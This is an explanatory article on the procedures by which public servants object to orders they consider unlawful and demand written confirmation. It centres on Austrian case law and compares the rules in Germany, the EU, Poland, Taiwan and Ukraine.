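# Requests for Written Confirmation of Contested Orders

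## Contested orders and why law puts them in writing

In many legal systems, a public servant who thinks an order is unlawful can say so to the superior who gave it, and the superior must then repeat the order in writing before the subordinate has to carry it out. An order here means any binding direction from a superior to a subordinate, which civil service laws usually call an "instruction". An order becomes contested once the subordinate disputes its lawfulness to the superior. Lawyers in Germany and Austria call this objection a remonstration.

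An Austrian police colonel tried to use the procedure on 24 April 1989. His police director, who was leading a training session, asked him to leave the room so that the ordinary policemen could talk freely about their problems with officers. When the colonel stayed, the director expressly ordered him to leave. The colonel replied that he had doubts about the order and wanted it in writing. The director declined and eventually left the room himself. A disciplinary commission later fined the colonel 3,000 schillings, and Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, upheld the fine in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 1991/2/21 90/09/0064* (1991). The colonel had invoked a real legal procedure but had never given a legal reason why the order might be unlawful.

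### The duty to obey

Austrian officials must support their superiors and follow their orders unless the constitution provides otherwise. The commission that fined the colonel gave three reasons for this duty. Orders keep the work of an authority uniform, an authority with powers of command and coercion cannot function without obedience, and obedience allows the head of an authority to answer for what happens there. The third reason matters most for contested orders because it ties obedience to responsibility, since a police director can hardly answer for a force that does not follow his orders.

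The German sociologist Max Weber made a similar argument in moral terms. Egger de Campo, a sociologist who teaches future officials in Berlin, quotes his account of the official's professional ethic in *Beamtentum ersetzen durch Beamtenmut*. If the superior authority insists on an order that the official thinks wrong, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if it matched his own conviction, and the person who gave the order bears the responsibility. Weber thought the whole apparatus would fall apart without this discipline. Egger de Campo criticises the passage as an ideal of obedience to the point of self-denial. Yet Weber's official objects before he obeys, and he carries out the order only after his superior insists and takes responsibility, as in the modern procedure but without the written confirmation.

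Chauvet (2015), in *Obedience/Disobedience and Civil Servants*, describes the same tension in French law between protecting the administration from disobedience and protecting the civil servant, who may be safest obeying an order he should have ignored.

### Four kinds of doubtful order

The Austrian statute and the judgments on it distinguish four kinds of doubtful order. Officials have different options for each, and not every doubt calls for a written answer.

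An Austrian official can refuse outright an order that requires a crime or comes from someone with no authority to give it. The official need not ask for written confirmation first, and receiving it would not oblige the official to commit a crime. The colonel conceded that his order was neither kind, because the director had authority over him and leaving a training room was not an offence.

A merely unlawful order breaks some legal rule but comes from a competent superior and does not require a crime. For example, a supervisor in a benefits office might tell a clerk to reject an application without the hearing that the statute prescribes. Because the legislature listed only two grounds for refusal, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof inferred that officials must in principle follow every other order, including one that breaks the law. A decision in the Austrian legal database JUSLINE uses the phrase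 "simply unlawful" for such orders.

Lastly, some orders are lawful but unwise. The colonel's complaints were of this sort, since he thought the director was making a show of power and ignoring every principle of good teaching. The judges replied that doubts about whether an order is expedient do not trigger the procedure. Officials may still voice such doubts. In Germany they even have a duty to advise their superiors, and Egger de Campo cites a commentator who speaks of an obedience that thinks along. But if the superior hears the advice and rejects it, the official has to comply.

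Written-confirmation rules work mainly on orders that are unlawful but don't require a crime and come from someone with authority to give them. If an order requires a crime or comes from someone without authority, the official already has a stronger remedy. If it is only unwise, there is no legal fault for the superior to consider. When an order is merely unlawful, the official's duty to obey conflicts with the administration's duty to act within the law. The procedure is a compromise that leaves the decision with the superior, who must repeat the order in writing.

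These groups are less clearly separated than the scheme suggests. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2009), orders on staffing matters also do not bind if the superior acted arbitrarily or used a simple order to impose a step that requires a formal administrative decision. Specialists can also disagree about whether an order is unlawful. In May 2025 Alexander Dobrindt, the German interior minister, ordered the federal police to apply a rule under which they can turn asylum seekers back at the border. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zurückweisung von Schutzsuchenden* (2025), a written exchange between opposition members of parliament and the government, contains both sides of the dispute that followed. The members quoted a law professor who considered the order evidently unlawful under European Union law. The government answered that an exception in the EU treaties for public order and internal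 security covered it. An officer at a border post cannot settle such a question on the spot, and a workable procedure has to allow for that.

### From order to execution

The details differ from country to country, but the procedure usually runs through five steps.

1. A superior gives an order, orally or in writing.
2. Before acting on it, the subordinate tells the superior why it seems unlawful.
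3. The duty to obey pauses.
4. The superior confirms the order in writing, or does not.
5. If the confirmation comes, the subordinate carries out the order. If it does not, the order lapses; in Austria it counts as withdrawn.

The unusual part of the procedure is the pause while the official waits for written confirmation. In Austria, the official's legal doubts need not be correct to justify the pause, as long as they are not frivolous. Otherwise officials would have to predict what a court might decide before they dared to speak, and the doubtful cases are the ones worth a second look. If delay would be dangerous, the subordinate must act without waiting.

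According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2007/12/13 2005/09/0130* (2007), an official in the city of Graz had no duty to follow an order until her superior confirmed it in writing, because she had stated her legal doubts about it and given reasons. The judges added that an order and its written repetition form a unit, so the confirmation does not create a second order.

German officials take their doubts about an order to their immediate superior and may then have to take the extra step of raising them with the next superior up, so that a second person looks at the order before it becomes final.

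### What the writing is for

A superior who has to sign an order has a reason to reconsider it. Abdul Halim Ali, a former chief secretary to the Malaysian government, offers some indirect support for this. In Free Malaysia Today's *If ministers ask to flout laws, record it, civil servants told* (2022), he recalled that ministers and politicians who want officials to break the rules ask by telephone rather than in writing, and he advised officials to record the calls. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but if people who give improper orders avoid leaving a record, requiring a written one should lead some of them to drop the order.

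Putting an order in writing also settles its wording. According to opposition members in the Deutscher Bundestag paper, the instruction that Dobrindt withdrew in 2025 was given orally in September 2015, so an important part of German border practice had rested on an oral order for almost ten years. Dobrindt replaced it with a letter, whose wording other people could examine. Under the letter, officers "can" refuse entry to asylum seekers arriving from a safe member state, and they may still pass recognisably vulnerable people on to the responsible offices. Two police unions nonetheless read the letter as making refusals compulsory, while the ministry called it clear and unambiguous, but all sides were arguing about the same text.

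Written confirmation also helps prove who gave an order. In a Sri Lankan judgment in the collection LawNet, a woman had lost her government-allocated housing and faced penal rent and a notice to quit, but the evidence did not establish that the respondent she blamed had ordered the cancellation. Justice Fernando held that when a minister gives an order orally, the recipient should record it in writing at the time. India's rules for senior officials go further. Under *The All India Services (Conduct) Rules, 1968*, an officer who acts on a superior's instructions must get them in writing wherever practicable, and otherwise must obtain written confirmation as soon as possible afterwards. This applies whether or not anyone disputes the order's lawfulness, so asking for confirmation need not look like an accusation, though the rule creates more paperwork than one limited to contested orders.

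Finally, written confirmation can shift responsibility away from the official. Tuora-Schwierskott (2023), in *Korpus służby cywilnej w Republice Federalnej Niemiec a prawo remonstracji*, explains that in Germany, once the superior has confirmed the order in writing, the official must carry it out but is not responsible for it. During the border dispute, the police union GdP (2025) sought similar protection for its members. If a court ever found the refusals at the border unlawful, the union wrote, nobody should hold officers responsible for following the minister, because only the federal government was responsible. The opposition members had responded to an earlier statement of this kind by pointing out that German officials bear full personal responsibility for the legality of their actions and must raise legal doubts with their superiors. An officer who objects and receives written confirmation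 can be relieved of that responsibility.

Lawyers have disagreed about which of these purposes comes first, and the answer determines which orders the procedure covers. The appeal board in the colonel's case thought the rule existed to protect staff by documenting who was responsible for a decision. It concluded that the rule covered only orders about how to handle official business, not orders to come to an office or leave a room. The board feared that staff could otherwise paralyse the service with objections. The judges ruled against the colonel but rejected this restriction, because nothing in the statute supported it and orders that concern only conduct may also have legal limits.

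Kucsko-Stadlmayer, who wrote a book on disciplinary law, had treated requests for written confirmation as a way for officials to obtain proof of an oral order. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 1998/3/25 94/12/0241* (1998), which repeats a ruling of 1989, expressly rejects that view. The judges tied the procedure to the rule of law and to democracy. The link to democracy is that a superior who departs from a statute puts his own will in place of parliament's. If proof were the only purpose, a written order would need no confirmation. In the judges' view, an official may object to any order, oral or written. The head of an Austrian prison, whose case is on JUSLINE, objected in February 1994 to a written order that had moved her to the psychological service of another prison.

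### Refusal, disclosure and resignation

An official who objects to an order is offering to obey it once the superior has answered, while one who refuses makes no such offer, and officials who confuse the two can be disciplined. In March 1996 an Austrian gendarme refused to get into a patrol car with his post commander for an urgent search, saying he felt his physical safety was at risk. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof upheld a reprimand (*TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2004/9/15 2001/09/0023*, 2004). It held that he had disobeyed without objecting, because his remark expressed fear and not legal doubt about the order. An appeal to conscience may not excuse refusal either. Egger de Campo mentions a German postman who would not deliver a mailing from the Church of Scientology; the Federal Administrative Court did not accept that his conscience released him from the duty to obey.

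Objections also stay inside the hierarchy, unlike reports to the press or an outside body. In 1963 Werner Pätsch, an employee of West Germany's domestic intelligence service, publicly questioned the legality of its wiretaps. He was acquitted of treason but convicted of breaching official secrecy, and he lost his job. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an employee in his position had to approach his superiors first, up to and including the minister. Egger de Campo points out that the head of the service had belonged to the Nazi SA and that the minister had joined the Nazi party in 1931. Her example shows a weakness of internal objection, which depends on the people the complaint is about. Since July 2023 a German statute has allowed officials to report breaches of law to internal and external offices and, in some cases, to the public. A stricter note to British officials, reproduced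 in Hansard (1987), reminded them that unauthorised disclosure exposed them to disciplinary action whatever their motive, and that the duty of confidence bound both serving and retired civil servants.

An official who resigns no longer has to carry out the order, but it remains in force. A successor will receive it, perhaps without learning that anyone had doubts, and the superior has not had to sign anything.

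### Origins in Germany and Austria

The objection rule assumes that an official serves the law as well as a superior. According to a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which Egger de Campo quotes, officials originally owed duty only to the ruler. As ideas of the state changed, they became servants of the state, with the task of upholding constitution and statute even against the state's own leadership. Most officials submitted willingly to the Nazis, which showed how little this task could mean in practice. In 1954 the sociologist Herbert von Borch argued that career officials have a right, or rather a duty, to resist political authority that abuses its power. In Austria, the constitution contains the duty to obey and the two grounds for refusal, while service codes contain the objection procedure. These codes include the federal act of 1979 and the codes of cities such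 as Vienna and Graz, which have similar provisions. The leading judgment, from 1989, concerned the Vienna code. German interest in the procedure revived in September 2026 over the prospect of a government led by the far-right party AfD in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. Rath (2026), in *Remonstration*, explained to newspaper readers when officials ought to object. News4teachers' *Hubig warnt Beamte vor rechtswidrigen Weisungen einer AfD-Landesregierung* (2026) reported that the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had warned the state's officials about unlawful orders from such a government.

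## What the objection must say, and when

Austria's rule on contested orders for federal officials is section 44 of the Civil Servants' Service Act 1979, which has three short paragraphs. The section does not define an objection or set a deadline for making one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (VwGH) has filled these gaps case by case, mostly since 1989.

### Section 44 and the constitution

JUSLINE's *§ 44 BDG 1979 Dienstpflichten gegenüber Vorgesetzten* gives the current wording of paragraph 1, which contains the duty to obey. A superior is any office-holder who supervises either an official's service or the substance of the official's work, so one official can have several superiors. VwGH (1989) concerned a department head in the province of Burgenland whose department dealt with schools and religious affairs. The judges held that the member of the provincial government responsible for those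 subjects was also his superior, and rejected his argument that only the people who supervised him as an employee counted.

Paragraph 2 lists the two grounds for outright refusal, a lack of authority and a breach of criminal law, and repeats a sentence in Article 20(1) of the constitution. Under the same article (JUSLINE, *Art. 20 B-VG*), officials work under the direction of the highest federal and provincial authorities, answer to their superiors and must follow their superiors' orders. Parliament can by statute free certain bodies from orders, for example those that run elections or check whether the administration acts lawfully.

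Paragraph 3 sets out the objection procedure for every other unlawful order. The official must state their concerns before following the order, unless danger makes it impossible to postpone the measure. The superior must then put the order in writing, or it counts as withdrawn.

Paragraph 3 creates a duty to object, although Austrian lawyers usually speak of a right of objection. Under Vienna's code for its own officials (JUSLINE's *§ 20 DO 1994 Dienstpflichten gegenüber dem Vorgesetzten*), an official who considers an order unlawful "may" state concerns before following it. The difference hardly affects an official who does object, and the VwGH has applied a ruling on an older Vienna code to federal officials because the provisions were comparable. It matters more when an official notices a legal fault and complies without objecting, because only the federal official has then neglected a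 duty.

In 1989, paragraph 3 of the federal provision covered orders from a "superior official", but the version in force since 1999 refers to a "superior". The newer wording better fits orders from ministers and members of provincial governments, who supervise officials without being officials themselves.

VwGH (2022) confirmed that the duty to follow merely unlawful orders applies even when the alleged breach concerns law that ranks above an ordinary statute. An official who believes that an order violates the constitution, but not that it is criminal or was given without authority, must therefore object and then comply if the superior confirms the order in writing. According to VwGH (1963), Article 20 binds subordinates to such orders without authorising superiors to give them, so a superior who confirms an unlawful order can require obedience and still be breaking the law.

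### Naming a legal concern

The leading case on objections, VwGH (1989), was decided on 30 March 1989 under Vienna's older code and concerned an order to take part in a medical examination. The judges required an objection to show the official's legal concerns and how the official thinks the position can be defended. The concerns must be legally conceivable but need not be correct. Wilful arguments that practically amount to an abuse of the procedure have no effect.

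The benefits clerk whose supervisor wants to skip the statutory hearing need only cite the rule on hearings and say that nobody has heard the applicant. The clerk would still have been right to wait for the written answer if a court later found that the rule did not apply to this kind of application. Saying only that the rejection seems harsh would not be enough, because that would not tell the supervisor what might be unlawful.

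The clerk in this example has no personal stake in the order, and the VwGH does not require one. VwGH (1998) held that an objection serves to keep orders lawful, whether or not they interfere with the official's own rights. This matters because many unlawful orders harm a member of the public who knows nothing about them, and the official who receives such an order may be the only person able to raise the problem before the harm occurs.

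An objection needs no particular form. It can be spoken and need not mention section 44. But the superior has to be able to recognise it as an objection, since an order can lapse if the superior fails to answer. An official in the province of Styria lost on this point in VwGH (2003). He had filed a protest against a measure and later described the protest sometimes as an objection and sometimes as an appeal. The protest raised no specific concern and did not allege that the measure broke the law, only that it was "unfounded". He had apparently also carried out the order without waiting for a written repetition, which the judges treated as a further sign that he had not been objecting.

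Section 44 also protects some officials who cannot tell whether an order is unlawful because its meaning is unclear. Under a 1990 ruling published on JUSLINE, an official who asks for clarification in time, or makes the need for it plain, must not be disadvantaged if the answer comes only after the order has taken effect. The superior must still put the order in writing, or it counts as withdrawn. This rule is generous, because someone who asks what an order means has not yet claimed that it breaks the law, but it stops superiors from benefiting from vague orders.

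### Raising it in time

An objection pauses the duty to obey only if the official makes it before carrying out the order. According to the official summary of a second ruling from 1989, VwGH (1989), the official must also object within a reasonable time after the order is given. The judges did not set a number of days.

The ruling concerned the department head from Burgenland. In March 1984 the responsible member of the provincial government ordered him in writing to pass on all incoming mail once his office had registered it. By September the politician had complained that the mail no longer reached him, and in October the head of the provincial administration told the department head to comply. On 20 November the department head wrote a letter that his superiors later described as reserving his concerns under section 44. The mail first reached the politician on 11 January 1985.

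The disciplinary authority thought the letter irrelevant. The VwGH accepted that such a reservation could matter in principle, even though the order was written, because the leading case had settled three months earlier that officials may object to written orders as well. But the letter failed because the department head had expressly relied on a different provision, a general duty to inform superiors, and because he had waited almost eight months to raise his concerns about an order that affected the daily running of the office. The judges counted from the original order in March, not from the reminder in October. If each reminder started a new period, an official could ignore an order for months and object when the superior finally insisted.

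The decision concerned only whether a disciplinary hearing should take place, so it did not settle whether he was guilty. But it shows that the reasonable time to respond depends on the kind of order. An instruction about each day's mail calls for a quick response because every day of silence is another day of disobedience. An order to prepare a report by the end of the year would presumably allow more time.

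When an order must be carried out at a fixed time, that time limits how late an official can object. In the medical examination case, the official had to appear at a fixed time, and VwGH (1989) held that the concerns must reach the superior early enough for written confirmation to be possible before then. An official who objects at the door of the examination room has told the superior before complying, as the statute requires, but has left no time for an answer.

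### The colonel in the training room

Most of these tests apply in the police colonel's case of 1991. In April 1989 the colonel, who was standing in for a colleague, refused to leave the training room. The director, who had held his post for four years, was using the sessions to get to know his policemen, and at three earlier sessions the officer on duty had left when asked. The colonel had come prepared to refuse. The disciplinary commission found that he had announced that, unlike his predecessor, he would not leave without protest.

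Witnesses agreed that he stayed calm throughout the exchange. On the same day he reported himself to the disciplinary authorities and filed a counter-complaint against the director. The authorities suspended him provisionally, but the commission lifted the suspension on 3 May. In October 1989 the commission fined him 3,000 schillings, about an eighth of his monthly take-home pay. It counted his clean record in his favour and held against him that he had defied the head of the authority in front of his men.

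The commission held that a superior had to put an order in writing only if the order was obviously unlawful and the official had pointed this out. The colonel rightly attacked this test in his appeal. It would have excluded doubtful cases, where the procedure is most useful, and it does not fit the VwGH's ruling, made less than a month before the incident, that an official's concerns need not be correct.

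The appeal board upheld the fine in February 1990 on other grounds. It found that the colonel had not identified any illegality. It also relied on its narrow reading of section 44, which excluded instructions to come or to leave, and cited the separate statute for public prosecutors in support. Staff could raise practical objections to such instructions, such as having something more urgent to do, but these were not legal concerns.

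The worry about paralysis that motivates this reading is reasonable, especially in a police force, where the board saw obedience as indispensable. The board added that an employee who kept objecting could undermine the superior's authority without fear of disciplinary action.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the board's reading but did not ignore the concern behind it. The judges gave the word "order" the same meaning in all three paragraphs of section 44, because the duty to obey in paragraph 1 belongs together with the legal limits in paragraphs 2 and 3. If an instruction to leave a room is an order that officials must obey, they can also object to it. An official might have good grounds to object if, for example, a statute entitled her to attend the meeting she was told to leave.

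The judges guard against paralysis by looking at the quality of the objection. Wilful or abusive arguments do not suspend the duty to obey, whatever the order is about. This is a better test than the board's because it stops the employee who objects to everything without also stopping the one who has a real legal point about an instruction to leave a room. An inventive official could probably still find a conceivable legal argument against many orders, but the superior can end the delay by writing and signing a sentence, and urgent measures do not have to wait. The director in the training room could have written his order on a sheet of paper in less time than the argument took. He refused because he believed that the statute did not require it.

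The colonel lost because section 44 gives officials no general right to receive orders in writing, as the judges stated in VwGH (1991). Spoken orders are valid, and the VwGH (2004) later repeated that an order needs no particular form. A superior has to put an order in writing only after the official has raised a legal concern, and the colonel had treated the demand for writing as if it were that objection.

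The colonel said that he had tried to state his concerns but the director had shouted him down. He argued that if this counted against him, any superior could defeat the procedure by being loud enough. The board replied that he had managed to ask for a written order several times, so he could have given a reason at the same time. The VwGH did not decide who was right about this. It held that even an official whose superior prevents him from speaking must explain later, before the disciplinary proceedings become final, which legal concerns he would have raised and on what basis. This is a sensible answer to the colonel's argument, because an official who was shouted down can still supply his reasons afterwards, while the shouting does not excuse an official who never had any.

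The colonel's explanations in the proceedings did not meet this standard. He said that the order "had no norm in it", apparently meaning that no legal provision supported it. The judges did not consider this a legal concern, and they thought his complaints about power and teaching concerned only whether the order was sensible. When they returned to the subject in a 1993 decision on JUSLINE, they cited the same failed arguments as examples.

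One of the colonel's arguments deserved a fuller answer. A written service order of March 1989 required an officer to be present during the director's visit, with the words "a quarter of an hour at the beginning" in brackets. The colonel read this as a duty to stay as long as the director did, and several witnesses confirmed that he had relied on the order in the room. The judges replied briefly that the head of an authority may change a written instruction orally, so they did not need to examine the supposed contradiction. That reply convincingly explains why the colonel was wrong, but under the court's own test an objection does not have to be right, and a conflict between two binding orders looks more like a legal concern than anything else he raised. The judges may have thought the argument too weak to be conceivable, but they did not explain this.

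The judges also hinted that the colonel might have failed because the order was urgent. An objection does not suspend an order that cannot wait, and a director standing in front of a class may have had no time to put the order in writing. The judges left this question undecided because the board had made no findings on it. Their wording is slightly confusing because it joins two conditions, the absence of urgency and the statement of legal concerns, with "or". The outcome only makes sense if an official needs both, since the judges rejected the complaint solely for lack of a stated legal concern.

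### Wider triggers in EU and Polish law

Austrian officials can start the procedure only by alleging that an order is unlawful. Other codes let officials object to more than that.

Article 21a of the EU Staff Regulations, the service code for officials of the Union's institutions, applies to orders that an official considers "irregular or likely to give rise to serious difficulties". The second ground can cover an order that breaks no rule. Suppose a manager tells an official to switch on a new payment system before the tests have finished. If no provision requires the tests, an Austrian official could only advise against the order, but an EU official could use the formal procedure by explaining that payments to thousands of farmers might fail.

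This broader trigger fits Article 11 of the Regulations, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, which requires officials to act solely with the interests of the Union in mind and to carry out their duties objectively, impartially and loyally. An official who foresees serious damage from a lawful order would serve those interests poorly by keeping quiet. But the broader trigger largely removes the boundary between legal and practical objections, which Austrian judges have worked to maintain. The word "serious" must limit objections instead. That limit would probably have excluded the police colonel's objection, because he would have had to explain what serious difficulty could follow from his leaving a room for a short time.

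Article 77 of Poland's Civil Service Act, in the version on gov.pl that is in force in 2026, requires members of the civil service to carry out their superiors' orders. A member who is convinced that an order is unlawful or shows signs of a mistake must inform the superior in writing, but must carry out the order if the superior confirms it in writing.

The reference to mistakes is useful because many bad orders are simple errors. A superior may have mixed up two companies or added an extra zero to a payment order. An official who notices the error does not have to find a legal rule that it breaks, and the superior will often be grateful. Austrian law has no such trigger, though the ruling on unclear orders helps when the error makes an order hard to understand. Disagreement with a policy is not enough in Poland either, since a superior who deliberately chose a poor policy has not made a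 mistake in this sense. But the preceding article requires civil servants to manage public money rationally, so a Polish official could perhaps argue that a grossly wasteful order is unlawful.

In other respects the Polish wording is stricter. It applies to officials who are "convinced" that something is wrong, whereas the VwGH refers to officials who have doubts. The Polish objection must be in writing, while an Austrian one can be an informal spoken remark. The writing requirement makes it harder to object on the spot, and Article 77 contains no express exception for orders too urgent for a written objection. But a written objection leaves little room for dispute about what the official said. The argument over whether the colonel had tried to state his concerns or had only demanded a signature could hardly have arisen under the Polish rule.

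An Austrian official "can" refuse an order that would break criminal law, while a Polish civil servant does not carry out an order that would lead to a crime or even a petty offence. The Polish civil servant must also immediately inform the director general, who heads the office's staff.

A Polish disciplinary case published on gov.pl involves the kind of order that can cause disputes under these rules. A superior told an official to prepare a version of a report without company names, and the official refused. The director general issued a written reprimand for the refusal, a disciplinary commission upheld it in August 2016, and the official appealed. Removing the names could have been a routine way to protect business information or an attempt to shield the companies. An official who suspected the latter could have put the suspicion in writing under Article 77 and asked the superior to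 confirm the order, instead of refusing.

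## What happens if the superior does not confirm in writing

Once an official has raised a legal concern in time, the superior has to respond. In Austria, if the superior does nothing, section 44 deems the order withdrawn, whatever the superior intended. Taiwan, Ukraine, Germany and the European Union handle an unanswered objection differently, and their rules differ mainly in who bears the consequences.

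### From objection to lapse in Austria

An objection suspends the duty to obey but does not cancel the order. Suppose the benefits clerk objects on Monday to an order to reject an application without a hearing, and the supervisor confirms it on Thursday. The clerk must carry out the order from Thursday but is not at fault for waiting until then.

The superior must reissue the order in writing even if the original was written, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 1990/10/22 89/12/0026* (1990) confirmed. Only a text written after the objection can show that the superior knew about the missing hearing and still wanted the rejection.

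The confirmation needs no set wording. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2012/5/22 2011/12/0170* (2012) requires only that the written reply, read objectively, show that the superior does not share the concerns and therefore wants the order to stand. A superior who writes "I have read your note about the hearing and I see it differently, please reject the application" has confirmed the order. "Thank you, I will look into it" would not be enough, because it leaves open whether the order stands. The case is less clear when a superior only resends the original instruction. A clerk who receives it an hour after objecting would probably understand that the superior has rejected the objection, and the ruling makes that objective meaning decisive.

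This test prevents an order from failing because the superior left out a formula. It also requires very little of superiors, who can confirm an order without answering the official's legal argument or reading the statute the official cited.

Written confirmation can come the same day or take more than a week, as two cases on JUSLINE show. In 2017 an authority ordered an official to hand over documents that it wanted for compensation claims by the federal government. On 2 June he objected by e-mail that the order violated his right to data protection and was disproportionate. The authority repeated the order by e-mail that day, and his documents arrived by post on 6 June. In his objection he had also requested, in case the authority repeated the order, a formal ruling that following it was not among his duties. He could therefore obey the order and still contest it. In the other case, a police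 official was ordered on 1 April 2020 to remain on sick leave, and the authority repeated the order in writing on 9 April. The Federal Administrative Court held that following the order was among his duties, so it still bound him despite the eight-day gap.

Section 44 sets no deadline for the superior to confirm an order, so it is hard to tell when an unconfirmed order counts as withdrawn. An order to appear at a fixed time presumably lapses when that time passes without confirmation. An order to write a report by the end of the year could remain in doubt for weeks. The official has no duty to obey in either case, so the uncertainty mainly affects the superior, who may not know whether a late confirmation still counts. The superior's safest course is to reissue the whole order in writing.

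The exchange ends once the superior confirms the order. The order and its repetition count as one order, as a 2015 ruling on JUSLINE reaffirms, so the official cannot object to the repetition and demand another.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 1997/6/26 95/09/0230* (1997) concerns a superior who did not answer a valid objection in writing. The judges held that this omission could neither create a duty to obey the order nor undo its withdrawal. They called the withdrawal a fiction, meaning that the law treats the order as withdrawn whether or not the superior withdrew it. A superior therefore cannot save the order by explaining afterwards that he had wanted it carried out. The ruling cites section 91 of the same act, on disciplinary liability. Officials commit a disciplinary offence by breaching a duty, and a lapsed order imposes none, so the authority cannot punish them for ignoring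 it.

The police colonel in the training room tried to rely on this rule. He argued that the order counted as withdrawn because his director had refused to write it down, and that the director had also withdrawn it by leaving the room. The appeal board rejected the second argument as hair-splitting, because the director had left only after the colonel's refusal made the planned discussion impossible. The board was right, since giving up on an order is different from withdrawing it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not need to discuss the director's departure. The colonel had raised no legal concern, so the order had never been suspended and the lack of a written version had no effect. Other officials who ignore an unconfirmed order also risk learning only in disciplinary proceedings that their objection was not good enough.

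When an order lapses, the task it concerned usually remains. The clerk still has to decide the application, and now has to follow the statute and hold the hearing. A clerk who rejected the application without a hearing could no longer cite the supervisor's order as justification.

### The stronger rule for Austrian prosecutors

Austria's Public Prosecution Act (Staatsanwaltschaftsgesetz, StAG) sets separate rules for orders to public prosecutors. Such an order can decide whether a suspect faces trial, so even a lawful one may raise suspicion of political influence.

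JUSLINE's *§ 30 StAG Weisungen innerhalb Staatsanwaltschaften* covers orders on how to handle a particular case. If a prosecutor considers such an order unlawful, the procedure is much the same as under section 44. But a prosecutor can also demand a written order without alleging illegality, and the order likewise lapses if the superior does not put it in writing. The wording even seems to cover a superior who has only hinted at the outcome he would like. The prosecutor could then insist on a proper order and would be free to ignore the hint if none came.

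The colonel thought he had this right to a written order. He would have lost under the prosecutors' rule too, because he made his demand orally and because an order to leave a training room does not concern the handling of a case.

Section 30 also lets prosecutors ask to be released from a case. The head of the office must agree if the prosecutor is convinced that the required conduct would be unlawful or indefensible, or has other reasons that deserve consideration. The request must be in writing and give sufficient reasons, and the head can refuse it if the measure is too urgent. Section 44 has no such option. Release spares prosecutors from acting against their own legal judgment, but it does not stop the order, because the head can reassign the case to a colleague who has no objection.

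Stricter rules apply to orders from the senior prosecution offices, which supervise the local ones. JUSLINE's *§ 29 StAG Weisungen der Oberstaatsanwaltschaften* requires such an order on a particular case to be in writing from the start, cite the section and give reasons. If special circumstances such as danger in delay make this impossible, the senior office may give the order orally but must confirm it in writing as soon as possible.

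The section also covers meetings, where a senior official might otherwise steer a case without giving a formal order. The local office must take minutes that record whether the participants reached a shared legal view or the senior office gave an order, and everyone present must sign them. The local office keeps the order or the minutes in its records and puts a copy in the investigation file. At the trial and appeal stages, it attaches the copy to its application for a court decision.

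JUSLINE's *§ 31 StAG Bekanntgabe von Weisungen*, in force since September 2025, determines who may disclose orders aimed at ending an investigation or obtaining a court decision. Until the investigation has legally ended or the court has decided, only the head of the prosecution office and the authorities above may do so. After that, revealing only that there was an order, who gave it and its direction no longer breaches official secrecy. A superior who confirms an order to drop a case must therefore expect that the public may hear about it. Section 44 creates no comparable pressure, since the confirmation can stay in a personnel file or an inbox.

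Germany's justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, proposed something similar in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Erhöhung der Transparenz von Weisungen gegenüber der Staatsanwaltschaft* (2024). The European Court of Justice had held in 2019 that German prosecutors did not offer enough guarantee of independence to issue European arrest warrants, partly because the law did not regulate when and in what form ministers could give them orders. The draft would require ministers to give orders with reasons and in text form, which includes e-mail, and to confirm oral orders by the following day. That deadline is clearer than the Austrian "as soon as possible", but the draft attaches no consequence to missing it, so a prosecutor who has received no confirmation by then would not know whether the order still stands.

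### Signature and refusal in Taiwan

Taiwan's Civil Service Protection Act, the *公務人員保障法* (2025), also provides for deemed withdrawal but makes it harder to trigger. Under Article 17, which the latest revision of July 2025 left unchanged, civil servants who consider an order unlawful must report this to their superior. If the superior considers the order lawful and issues it in signed writing, the civil servants must obey unless it violates criminal law. If the superior does not issue a signed order, they may request one, and the order counts as withdrawn if the superior refuses.

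The rule has required a signature since 2017. According to the official explanation of that reform, *公務人員保障法部分條文修正總說明* (2017), the older version required only writing, which left doubt about whether an order came from the superior. An unsigned memo might come from a deputy or an assistant, and a superior could later disown it. Austrian law seems less demanding, since the authority in the data protection case confirmed its order by e-mail.

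Article 17 does not cover a superior who neither signs nor refuses. It sets no deadline for answering, and a superior who has not answered has not clearly refused. A Taiwanese civil servant may therefore be unable to get rid of an unlawful order if the superior stays silent. The legislature could have dealt with silence here, as it did for resignations in the same reform. Under Article 12-1, an agency that fails to decide on a resignation within thirty days counts as having accepted it.

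The official does not seem to have to obey until the superior signs the order. According to the explanation of the 2017 reform, only a signed order creates the duty to obey. But the order does not lapse, and the superior can still sign it months later. It would make sense to treat a long silence after a clear request as a refusal to confirm. Otherwise a superior could keep the order pending by never answering.

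### One day to answer in Ukraine

Article 9 of Ukraine's civil service law (*Про державну службу*, July 2017 version) requires civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful to demand written confirmation. The superior then has one day to confirm or cancel the order in writing. If the civil servant has not received confirmation by then, the order counts as cancelled.

The list of changes in the Верховна Рада's *Про державну службу* (2016) shows that Parliament amended the law at least nine more times between October 2017 and October 2019, so the current wording of Article 9 may be different.

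The deadline removes the uncertainty of the Austrian rule, since both sides know after a day whether the order stands. But a lawful order can lapse through an ordinary mishap, such as the supervisor spending that day travelling. The article also does not specify whether the day must be a working day, which matters when the demand arrives on a Friday afternoon.

Ukrainian law also requires superiors who change their minds to cancel the order in writing. In Austria, a superior who realises that an order was a mistake can let it lapse without recording the decision. A Ukrainian superior who does the same breaches a duty, even though the order still lapses.

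If the confirmation arrives, the official must carry out the order and at the same time report it in writing to the next level of management. Higher managers can cancel orders issued by lower managers, so the report gives them a chance to stop an unlawful one. But the official does not have to wait for their response, so a quick order may already have been carried out by the time they read the report.

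### Referral upwards in Germany and the EU

German federal officials follow section 63 of the Federal Civil Servants Act (2024 text, oeffentlicher-dienst.info). If the immediate superior upholds an order and the official still doubts that it is lawful, the official must turn to the next superior up. Once that superior confirms the order, the official generally has to carry it out. The confirmation has to be in writing only if the official asks for it.

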